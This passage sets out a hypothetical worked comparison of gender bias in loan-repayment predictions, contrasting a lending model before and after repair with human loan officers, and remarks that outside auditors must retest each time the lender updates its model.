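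Suppose that after a year, the gap between men and women who would repay is 9 points with the current model and 5 with the repaired one, compared with 12 points with ordinary officers and 6 with officers who see their figures. Seeing their figures reduced the officers' gap by 6 points, while the repair reduced the model's by 4. The officers were therefore easier to correct, but the repaired model is still slightly less biased than the officers who saw their figures. The outsiders would have to repeat the test whenever the lender updated its model, and Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished testing the old one.
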